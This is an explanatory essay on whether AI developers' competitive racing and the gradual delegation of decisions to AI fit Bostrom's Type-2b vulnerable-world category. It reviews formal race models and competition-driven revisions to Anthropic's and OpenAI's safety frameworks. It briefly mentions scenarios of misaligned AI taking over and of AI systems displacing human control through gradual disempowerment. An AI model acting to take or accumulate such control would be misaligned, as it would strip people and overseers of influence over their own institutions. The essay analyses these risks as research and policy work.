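# AI Racing and Gradual Delegation to AI as a Type-2b Vulnerability

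## What is a Type-2b vulnerability, and what would have to be true for AI to be one?

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will sooner or later acquire some capability that makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first becomes far better at policing individuals or at getting states to cooperate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated it precisely in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper in the journal *Global Policy*, and sorted the ways it could come true into four types. In Type-2b, a great many people or organizations each do something slightly harmful because it benefits them, and the combined harm devastates civilization even if no one intends it. His example is a version of global warming much worse than the real one.

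Two patterns in AI could be Type-2b vulnerabilities. The companies that train the most capable AI models compete hard, and each has a reason to reduce its precautions to keep up. Firms, governments and individuals that use AI also have reasons to let it make more of the decisions that people used to make. Neither pattern is obviously a Type-2b vulnerability, because the definition is fairly demanding and each pattern is a doubtful fit for a different part of it.

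### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity cannot put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks it has been lucky not to draw a black one so far. His example of a near miss is nuclear fission. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If physics had allowed one to be made from a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery, any able science student could have destroyed a city, and no government could have kept the method secret for long.

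Bostrom uses "technology" to cover ideas, institutional designs, organizational techniques and ideologies as well as machines. An AI black ball could therefore be a particular model or a way of using models to run companies and ministries. He also admits that the image of a single hand reaching into the urn is misleading, and suggests picturing a crowd of prospectors all reaching in at once for gold and glory.

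The hypothesis itself is conditional. If technological development continues, it will at some point yield a set of capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That is his name for a world order with three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
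- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems or protects global commons, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many actors pursue money, power, status, comfort or convenience, and a few (the "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

The anarchy is a matter of degree, and it exists within states as well as between them, since even well-run states fail to prevent every murder. The hypothesis therefore does not imply doom, because a world could contain a black ball and survive if it had changed enough beforehand. Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Looser versions are much older. LessWrong's encyclopedia-style entry *vulnerable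 world hypothesis* traces one to Bertrand Russell's 1945 speech to the House of Lords about the atomic bomb.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts longer than a decade. Fifteen per cent of humanity is now more than 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is over twice the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years. Writers on AI risk often use a lower threshold. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues against competing to build human-level AI first, counts a risk as catastrophic if it is a chance of at least 100 million deaths or something of comparable moral weight. An AI disaster could meet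 that standard with less than a tenth of the deaths in Bostrom's definition.

Bostrom also defines a stricter version, the existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis (x-VWH), which replaces devastation with existential catastrophe, meaning the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent ruin of its future potential. He mostly uses the lower threshold of devastation because he wants to know whether the default condition is dangerous enough to justify leaving it, which might mean mass surveillance or something close to world government. People who dislike both might still accept them to prevent a nuclear holocaust, even one that left survivors. The phrase "at least as bad as" includes harms other than deaths and lost output, but Bostrom gives no scale for weighing them, which is a problem when the harm is a slow loss of human control.

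### Four ways to be vulnerable

In a Type-1 vulnerability ("easy nukes"), some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will make devastation extremely likely. The more destructive the technology is, the less easy it has to be. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one crude bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, civilization probably would not last long.

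In a Type-2a vulnerability ("safe first strike"), powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do it. By the mid-1960s both nuclear superpowers had forces, many of them on submarines, that could survive a surprise attack and hit back, which made striking first much less attractive. Bostrom asks the reader to imagine that submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. The side that fired first would then have come through mostly intact, or believed it would, and mutual fear alone might have started the war.

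A Type-2b vulnerability ("worse global warming") exists if, at some level of technology and in the default condition, "a great many actors face incentives to take some slightly damaging action" and the combined effect of those actions is civilizational devastation. Bostrom's example is a planet whose climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than Earth's.

Type-0 ("surprising strangelets") covers hidden risks, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the whole planet into an exotic form of matter. Bostrom also requires that the disaster come from bad luck rather than a failure to coordinate. The key actors would have gone ahead even if they had all been able to agree on a plan, because they wrongly thought the benefits outweighed the harms. So if every AI developer in the world, acting together, would have built the same fatal system in good faith, then competition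 was not the problem and neither Type-2 label fits.

### What separates 2a from 2b

Ordinary motives are enough to cause the damage in both Type-2 cases. Global warming would be no problem if only a small fraction of the people who could drive chose to. It would be less alarming that a handful of people can start a nuclear war if only one person in a million would ever want to. The danger comes when launching looks prudent to any normal leader with that power. Easy nukes are different, since only someone with very unusual values would blow up a city when he would suffer greatly for it.

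The first-strike and warming cases differ in how much each actor can do alone. One government can devastate civilization in the first-strike case, while the warming case needs no such actor, and each participant's own effect is insignificant. A world with nuclear-armed governments can still have a Type-2b vulnerability, as long as the devastation in question does not depend on any one of them.

The border between Type-2a and Type-2b is less clear than this suggests. Type-2a covers risks as well as harms that are certain. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had calculated a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that they would have needed ten more years to settle the question. The project's leaders might have tested the bomb anyway because they feared a German one. He treats this as Type-2a, where the harm is a risk externality, meaning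 a chance of harm that one actor imposes on others who have no say. In a note, he puts a race to build superintelligent AI in the same class. He also describes a set of regimes that reach the threshold only jointly, each by killing a large part of its own population, and calls this a special case of Type-2a. So for Bostrom, a Type-2b vulnerability apparently has to involve many weak actors, as well as harms that add up.

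The damage in a Type-2b case can build up as a bad social equilibrium, not only as a physical stock like carbon dioxide in the air. Bostrom's second example is a "runaway mob" that kills anyone who refuses to join it. Each recruit joins to stay alive and makes the mob more dangerous for the next person to refuse. He thinks an invention that made criminal organizations easier to scale could produce such an equilibrium. Some AI worries seem closer to this example than to climate change, because one firm's reliance on AI can make it harder for the next firm to do without it.

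The label also matters in practice. Bostrom thinks unilateral caution may not help much against a Type-2a vulnerability and would do "basically nothing" against a Type-2b one.

### How small a temptation is enough

A Type-2b vulnerability requires a temptation that a large part of the relevant population would give in to. Bostrom uses a thought experiment to explore how strong that temptation would need to be. Suppose almost everyone can take some private action that saves them a fraction X of their annual income, and that the side effects devastate civilization if half the world's population takes it. Few people would take it at X = 0, but more would as X rises. The critical value X* is the saving at which half the population would take the action. Bostrom finds it plausible that X* is small, perhaps less than 1 per cent.

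Some rough numbers, which are not his, make the guess easier to believe. Suppose eight billion people have equal incomes and the devastation just reaches his economic threshold, with half of world income lost for ten years. Everyone then loses five years' income. If four billion people took the action, each person's own act accounts for one four-billionth of his loss, or about 0.04 seconds' income. A saving of 1 per cent gives him more than three and a half days' income in a single year, so narrow self-interest overwhelmingly favours taking the action. But when the world's total loss is divided among the four billion who caused it, each has cost humanity ten years' income, which is "slight" compared with the total but enormous compared with what he gained.

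Bostrom infers that X* is under 1 per cent from how little most people give to global charity, which is thin evidence. He concedes that people might sacrifice more to avoid contributing to a global harm than to bring about a global good, which would raise X*. But his argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. If a dramatic rise in altruism doubled X* from 1 to 2 per cent, it would save only the worlds in which the action is worth between 1 and 2 per cent of income, and a profitable new technology could easily be worth more.

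A fraction of income may understate the pressure on a company in a competitive market, because a company that holds back could go out of business.

### The test in five clauses

Taken apart, the definition of Type-2b gives five requirements, and a candidate has to meet all of them.

1. *Many actors.* A great many actors take the action, and none of them matters much individually.
2. *Incentives with wide appeal.* The reasons for acting move normally motivated people, as money and convenience do. A harm that depends on fanatics fails here.
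3. *Slight damage per act.* Each act does some harm, and only a little. An act that does good on balance is as much of a problem for this clause as one that could wreck civilization by itself.
4. *A combined effect.* The acts produce the outcome together. If one of them would have been sufficient, the others did not contribute to a Type-2b catastrophe; they merely happened alongside it.
5. *Devastation.* The outcome reaches Bostrom's threshold, or the existential one if the claim is about x-VWH.

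All five apply within the semi-anarchic default condition, so a harm that existing institutions can manage does not count, however many people contribute to it. For example, many users of industrial chemicals damaged the ozone layer, but states dealt with the problem through a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, without leaving that condition.

### Two candidates

The racing candidate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Each keeps some safety margin of testing, safeguards and delay beyond what it needs to ship a working product. These margins take time, so a developer that trims its own can get ahead or stay level. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) warned that stronger competition could give developers more reason to underinvest in safety and security. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) compared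 the result to the nuclear arms race, in which taking part may serve each side's short-term interests but leaves humanity worse off. Much of the exposure falls on outsiders. The 272 experts who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rated AI users and other affected people as highly to extremely vulnerable to nearly all of 24 risks, and developers as moderately vulnerable. The incentive clause therefore looks easy for this candidate to satisfy. The obvious difficulties are the number of actors and the form of the harm, since a thinner margin adds a chance of disaster but may do no visible damage. *Against racing to AGI* also holds that one side's conduct affects how likely its adversary is to race. If so, a developer's restraint can make a difference, unlike a single driver's restraint in the case of global warming.

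The delegation candidate concerns everyone else as well. Delegation here means letting an AI system make or carry out decisions that a person used to make. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. As AI replaces that labour and thought, the systems need people less and may drift away from what people want, and drift in one can worsen drift in the others. The argument relies on competition, in which firms that insist on strict human oversight lose ground to firms that hand over control, and it does not require an AI system that seeks power. Delegation fits the Type-2b requirements that many actors be involved and that they have incentives to act, but it fits less well with the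 requirements that each action be slightly damaging and that the combined effect be devastation. A post titled *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* objects that handing decisions to AI that shares human aims could be a very good outcome, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios as a class. Kulveit and colleagues claim that the outcome would be an existential catastrophe, which would satisfy x-VWH. Yet in the milder path they describe, GDP grows and people stay comfortable while their influence shrinks, so the loss would not show up in deaths or lost output, the two measures Bostrom uses.

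In an interview, Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), Bostrom judged AI and biotechnology to be "at least a little bit off" from a stage of civilization-destroying vulnerability. His list of risks to manage included the systemic problems that might arise when many AI-powered organizations compete. He found information systems such as social media harder to judge, because a vulnerability there could be far advanced before anyone clearly noticed it.

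## Why would competing developers take more risk than any of them wants?

A developer that delays bears all the disadvantages of its delay, while the lower chance of disaster benefits its rivals and the public as much as itself. Each developer may therefore keep a smaller safety margin than it would choose if it could hold the others to the same rule. Philosophers and economists have modeled this argument formally. In their models, competition can push developers to take more risk than they would choose together, but the models differ on whether a developer will hold back if it expects a disaster to ruin it along with everyone else.

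### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. A team can go faster by taking fewer precautions, the first to finish wins, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

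A two-team example, simpler than their model, shows how the trade works. Let *s* be the winner's safety level, which is the chance that its AI does no harm. The leader has a head start of *d*, so the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety level at least *d* lower. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the loser, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to both. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds losing as bad as disaster.

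If the laggard lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams and *s* is the leader's safety level. If it cuts its own safety just enough to overtake, it gets about *s* − *d*, where *d* is the leader's head start. Overtaking is better whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader cannot keep its safety above that level without giving the laggard a reason to undercut it. With a head start of 0.2 and maximum enmity, that level is 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles it to 0.4. If the teams are level, any enmity drives safety to zero.

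Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams and extra enmity between them can both make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill in building the AI. The example shows the effect of enmity directly. Extra teams would tend to shrink the leader's head start, since the best of many rivals is likely to be closer behind than a single one. Less expectedly, *Racing to the precipice* also found that the risk rises as the teams know more about each other. One plausible reason is that a team that can see it is only slightly behind knows exactly how little safety it has to give up to win.

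### Bearing a third of the hazard

Gan (2026) models a similar race numerically in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. More capability research ends the period sooner but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up.

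A catastrophe caused by any developer wipes out the stakes of all of them. If there is none, every developer keeps its business and one of them also wins a commercial prize, with better odds for those who arrive earlier. A developer's expected payoff is

e^(−*H*) × e^(−*rT*) × (*B* + *p*Π).

Here *H* is the cumulative hazard from all developers, so e^(−*H*) is the chance of no catastrophe. *T* is the month this developer arrives, *r* is its monthly discount rate, *B* is the value of its business, Π is the prize and *p* is its chance of winning it.

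Gan then asks when a developer would accept one more month of delay. He defines "the value of a month" as the hazard that the extra month removes if every developer delays. Suppose there are *N* developers and none is ahead.

1. A developer that delays alone removes only 1/*N* of that hazard, because it runs only one of the *N* projects.
2. It loses *r* by arriving later.
3. It also loses some of its chance at the prize. That costs it κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds and π is the prize's share of everything the developers could win.
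4. Delay pays only if the gain in the first step is at least as large as the two losses. Multiplying through by *N*, the value of a month has to reach *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

The hurdle is much lower under a common rule that binds every developer to the same research share. The whole hazard then counts, and some developer wins the prize whatever the pace, so delay is worthwhile as long as the value of a month is at least *r*. In Gan's baseline, with three developers, *r* is 0.25 per cent, κ is 0.075 and π is one half. This puts the hurdle at about 8.3 per cent a month for a racing developer and 0.25 per cent under the common rule, a ratio of 33.

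The table gives Gan's results when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
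| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Each of the three developers would have an expected payoff more than three times as high under the common rule as in the race, according to the payoff formula with the figures for survival and delay. They race anyway because any one of them would gain by speeding up while the others kept to the rule. The common rule is also based only on the developers' own stakes. Gan leaves out consumers and everyone else's losses, so a rule that counted those too could be stricter or looser.

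With a starting risk of 25 per cent, the gap is smaller but still large. The chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent under racing and 3.8 per cent under the common rule, and the racing hurdle is about seven times the common one.

The gap arises because each developer counts only a third of the hazard it adds (the externality) and because developers compete for the prize. Gan removes each cause in turn. If arriving early did not improve a developer's odds, the three would devote 0.33 per cent of their computing power to capability research and run a 12 per cent risk. If each instead counted all the hazard from its own research but still competed for the prize, they would devote 3.1 per cent and run a 33 per cent risk. Neither cause alone brings the risk close to 75 per cent, because a developer that ignores two thirds of the hazard will also accept the same risk for a third of the prize. Averaged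 over the two orders in which the causes can be removed, the contest explains 65 per cent of the gap in the high-risk case and 44 per cent in the low-risk one.

Adding developers strengthens both forces, since each developer accounts for less of the hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from. The hurdle rises from 5.0 per cent a month with two developers to 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. This assumes that a fixed total hazard is split among the developers. If each new developer adds its own hazard instead, the amount of research each developer does can fall as the field grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, from one developer to five.

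### How far to trust the numbers

Gan describes his inputs as illustrative. Two of them, the 18 months and the 75 per cent, come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Another, the 25 per cent, is the probability that a second group, Samotsvety Forecasting, gives for misaligned AI taking over by 2100. Gan also assumes that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research, and he chooses κ to fit. The model's result is how much slower the same developers would go if a rule bound them all.

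The fit fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes 50 per cent an equilibrium. The same danger is packed into fewer months, and a developer that speeds up avoids more exposure to it. The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, because discounting and the externality are then enough to push developers past 50 per cent without any prize. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent. Those estimates aren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff, so they don't contradict his inputs, but the baseline doesn't work for a reader who takes them at face value.

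Gan's model makes the more basic assumption that safety knowledge grows with time and makes every later stage less dangerous. If it did not grow, waiting would only prolong exposure to risky systems, and developers would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.

### What one cautious developer can do

Gan starts from a race with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and calculates what happens if one of the three developers limits its capability research while the other two respond as they like. The calculation covers three different limits.

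| Limit on one developer's research | Rivals' research | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three had the same limit | Share of the common rule's benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

A fall from 75 to 57 per cent is worthwhile. Bostrom thought that unilateral caution does almost nothing against a Type-2b vulnerability, so in this respect a three-way race looks more like Type-2a.

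However, Gan's formula for the contest implies that the cautious developer's chance of the prize drops from one in three to about one in eighty, because it arrives some four years after its rivals. Even counting its better odds of survival, its expected payoff is roughly a fifth lower than if it had kept racing, so a developer that cared only about its own stake would not choose caution.

More safety work at every developer lowers the risk much less when nothing limits their speed. Gan raises the safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power for all three developers. The racing developers respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the risk falls to 53.6 per cent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1 per cent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them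 to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so Gan expects it to lower the risk somewhat without slowing the race.

### When developers can watch each other

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share and keeps it. Real companies can change course when a rival does, which makes restraint easier to sustain. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a full stop (0) to full speed (1). The level of capability that society can handle safely rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below that level, but once it goes above, both firms face a risk of disaster that never falls, and may rise, as the gap grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

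Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. The firms can either race, with both always advancing at full speed, or pace. Equally capable firms that pace advance together at speed *g* and stay on the safe line. If one is ahead, it can wait there for the other to catch up, as long as safety is not too far behind.

Racing adds 1 − *g* to a firm's speed. If both race, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), since part of the gain from its own progress goes to offset its rival's. A leader that slows while the other races gives up more, namely (1 − *g*)α. These two amounts divide the possibilities into three:

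- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race, and no equilibrium keeps them pacing forever.
- If it is between the two amounts, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows.

Where the hazard varies with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.

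In one of their examples, two firms can take more risk than either wants simply because each expects the other to race. Here α is 2, β is 1, *g* is one half and the discount rate is 3, so the dividing lines are at 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9. If the firms start level on the safe line, the formulas make pacing together worth 0.40 to each and racing together worth 0.345, so both want to pace. But suppose one firm is slightly ahead and its rival will race no matter what. Slowing until the rival catches up and then racing again is worth 0.3396 to the leader, while racing at once is worth 0.3448, about 1.5 per cent more, so the leader races.

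In the low-hazard case, by contrast, both firms prefer the race. The hazard is low at each moment, but firms that race forever never get back to safety, so a disaster becomes certain in the long run. They accept this because they get the profits first and discount the distant future. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms lose only their own profits in a disaster, so an agreement between the firms would not help the public.

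Besides a high hazard, faster progress on safety and greater patience favour pacing, while secrecy works against it. Suppose each firm sees the other's progress only after a fixed lag, when a new model is released. A firm that cheats can then race unnoticed for the whole lag and keep the lead it gains, even if its rival starts racing on finding out. If the hazard is low, pacing is impossible whatever the lag. At intermediate hazards it can survive only if the lag is short, and at high enough hazards it is possible at any lag. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

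This seems to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding that information makes a race more dangerous. But in their model, each team makes one choice and can't respond to the others, so knowledge of a rival only helps a team decide how much safety to give up. When firms can respond, the same knowledge lets them catch a cheat early, so the cheat gains less. Which result applies may depend on how close the race is to its end, when firms have little time left to respond.

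### A catastrophe that deters no one

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms become more careful as the danger grows. Tan (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which considers two players close to deploying human-level AI. The first to deploy takes nearly everything. Let *v* be the value of the AI if it is safe, *q* the chance that it is safe, *C* the cost of a catastrophe to each player and *I* the leader's investment. The follower gets a share *S* of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero.

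The leader's expected payoff is (1 − *S*)*qv* − (1 − *q*)*C* − *I*, and the follower's is *Sqv* − (1 − *q*)*C*. Both include the same catastrophe term, (1 − *q*)*C*, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better once *v* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*q*), however large *C* is. But the leader's expected payoff is positive only if *v* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *q*)*C*)/((1 − *S*)*q*), which rises with *C*. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region. In it, players rush to deploy something they expect to leave them worse off than if nobody had deployed it.

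For example, take *S* = 0, *q* = 0.5 and *I* = 1. A player prefers leading to following once the AI is worth 2. If the harm from a catastrophe is 100, deployment breaks even only when the AI is worth 102. Raising the harm to 1,000 moves the break-even point to 1,002, but players still prefer leading once the AI is worth 2. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't deter players from leading, and it widens the range of AI values for which deployment is irrational for the group.

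The algebra is right, but the result depends on what a player expects to happen if it waits. Tan assumes that the rival then deploys, and says explicitly that waiting does not change the chance of catastrophe. His model lets safety improve with research time, but his comparison between leading and following holds that time fixed, so it leaves out the benefit of a longer wait. It also leaves out the possibility that both players hold back.

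The answer changes if one player's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe by some amount δ. Restraint then reduces that player's expected loss by δ*C*, and the player should hold back if this is more than the prize it gives up. In Tan's model δ is zero, so *C* doesn't affect the decision. If δ is even slightly positive, a big enough catastrophe outweighs any fixed prize. In Gan's model δ is substantial, since one developer out of three can cut the risk by 18 percentage points. Tan's contrast with nuclear deterrence supports this reading. Under deterrence, a side that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, and a first strike becomes less attractive as the expected destruction from war increases.

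δ can also be negative, at least in a developer's own estimate. Suppose it believes that its AI would be safe with probability *q*₁ and its rival's with a lower probability *q*₂. Deploying first then has an added attraction of *C*(*q*₁ − *q*₂), which Tan calls the saviour premium. The more such a developer fears a catastrophe, the sooner it wants to deploy. If both sides think this way, at least one of them is wrong, and their concern for safety speeds up the race.

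These models differ largely in their factual assumptions about whether a developer that holds back makes the catastrophe less likely or only changes who causes it. The answer probably depends on the stage of the race. A company years from the finish can leave time for safety research by holding back, while one that expects its rival to deploy next week may be able to do very little to reduce the risk.

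### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if the United States and China understood the risks of racing to build superintelligent AI, each would prefer that nobody, including itself, built it. A state would want to win the race because it expected a decisive military advantage. But an AI powerful enough to defeat any army would be disastrous to lose control of, and a rival might start a war to stop the project. Even if the project succeeded, whoever controlled the AI would have enough power to threaten democracy at home. People who call an AI race inevitable often have in mind something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off. The paper argues that this is the wrong model for a race to superintelligence between the two countries.

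That makes the race a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium, because a state that broke it would go from 10 to 2, but so is mutual racing. The middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's model has the same structure.

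The more a state prefers mutual restraint, the less trust it needs. With these payoffs, it should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. Katzke and Futerman say that their analysis survives even if the preference for restraint is mild. This is true in that both equilibria remain, but the cooperative one becomes much more fragile. If mutual restraint were worth 2.1 instead of 10, a state would need to be over 90 per cent sure that its rival would hold back.

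Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a shared disaster can fail to prevent a race. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligent AI carries a 10 per cent chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build the AI, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about its own survival would then build, despite the risk to everyone. If inspections could bring the 20 per cent below 10, the same state with the same values would hold back. Katzke and Futerman therefore put most of their hope in verification. They think a superintelligence project would be a good candidate for inspection because it would be easy to distinguish from ordinary AI.

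Tan accepts that a race can start out this way. He cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that their players have yet to decide whether to race, while his are already racing and each assumes the other will accelerate. He partly agrees with Katzke and Futerman about monitoring. Reliable evidence that a rival is years away would let a leader stop and work on safety, but evidence that the rival is about to finish could provoke a last-minute sprint. He thinks verification must therefore come with a promise to share the prize. In his model, neither player has any reason to go first if they split the value equally.

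*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence from people playing a simplified race. Players chose between options labelled Safe and Unsafe, and their choices depended on what the opponent had done before. People would behave this way in a trust dilemma, but it would be a mistake in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where the best choice is the same whatever the other player does. Players who were behind were also more likely to choose Unsafe. If developers behave similarly, a race could restart after a period of mutual caution just because one of them has fallen behind.

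## Have developers cut safety margins because of competition?

At least one leading developer has weakened its promises about future safety margins because of competition, and has said so openly. There is much less evidence that any developer has cut existing testing or safeguards to keep up with a rival. In the summer of 2026, two leading companies paused parts of their work without any agreement that others would do the same.

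Most of the public evidence comes from the companies' safety frameworks, in which each developer lists dangerous capabilities that its models might acquire and the safeguards it will have ready when they do. These frameworks are a poor measure of actual safety margins, because a company can weaken its commitments without reducing its safeguards, or rush its tests without changing its commitments.

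### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, committing to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the new approach to "a collective action problem". The company argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

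Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which roughly means one that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons development or AI.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has catastrophic risk under control. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
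- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, where competition is likely to do the most harm. Anthropic later said, in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too, but it didn't commit to doing so.

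This is very direct evidence of competitive pressure on a safety policy. However, Anthropic changed a promise about the future, and it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, found that the company had not lowered any existing safeguard but had given up some stronger ones planned for later. For example, it had committed to protecting its more capable future models from theft by state-level attackers, and it now only recommends this for the industry as a whole.

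The old promise may also have been weaker than it looked. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version extended this to whenever another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also points to the exceptions, but accepts that readers could easily think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". In the LessWrong discussion of the post, a commenter quoted an earlier promise to delay "if needed" and found it strange to read an unstated exception for rivals into it. The blogger TheZvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, summed up the new position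 as no commitment to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else releases one first.

Anthropic has changed its default, even if its policy always allowed exceptions. It used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals had weaker ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will raise them if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The two rules could lead to the same safeguards when companies know how careful their rivals are. They differ when a company can't tell, which is probably most of the time.

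Anthropic also gave reasons that have less to do with rivals. Anthropic (2026) wrote that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available before such studies finish. Anthropic also cited an anti-regulatory political climate and the difficulty of meeting the highest standards alone. The research institute RAND describes its top level of security for AI models as "currently not possible", so even a company without competitors could not meet it.

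### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Under the framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. A "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development.

OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions for doing so: OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

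The condition about overall risk is easiest to meet when the rival has been most reckless. If a dangerous system is already on the market, a second one may add little risk, and a company can argue that its own release hardly matters. Williams and Freund see a similar incentive in Anthropic's old escape clause, which gave the company a reason to argue that its marginal contribution to the risk was small. If "more protective" means more protective than the rival, OpenAI could still lower its safeguards almost to the level of the least careful developer.

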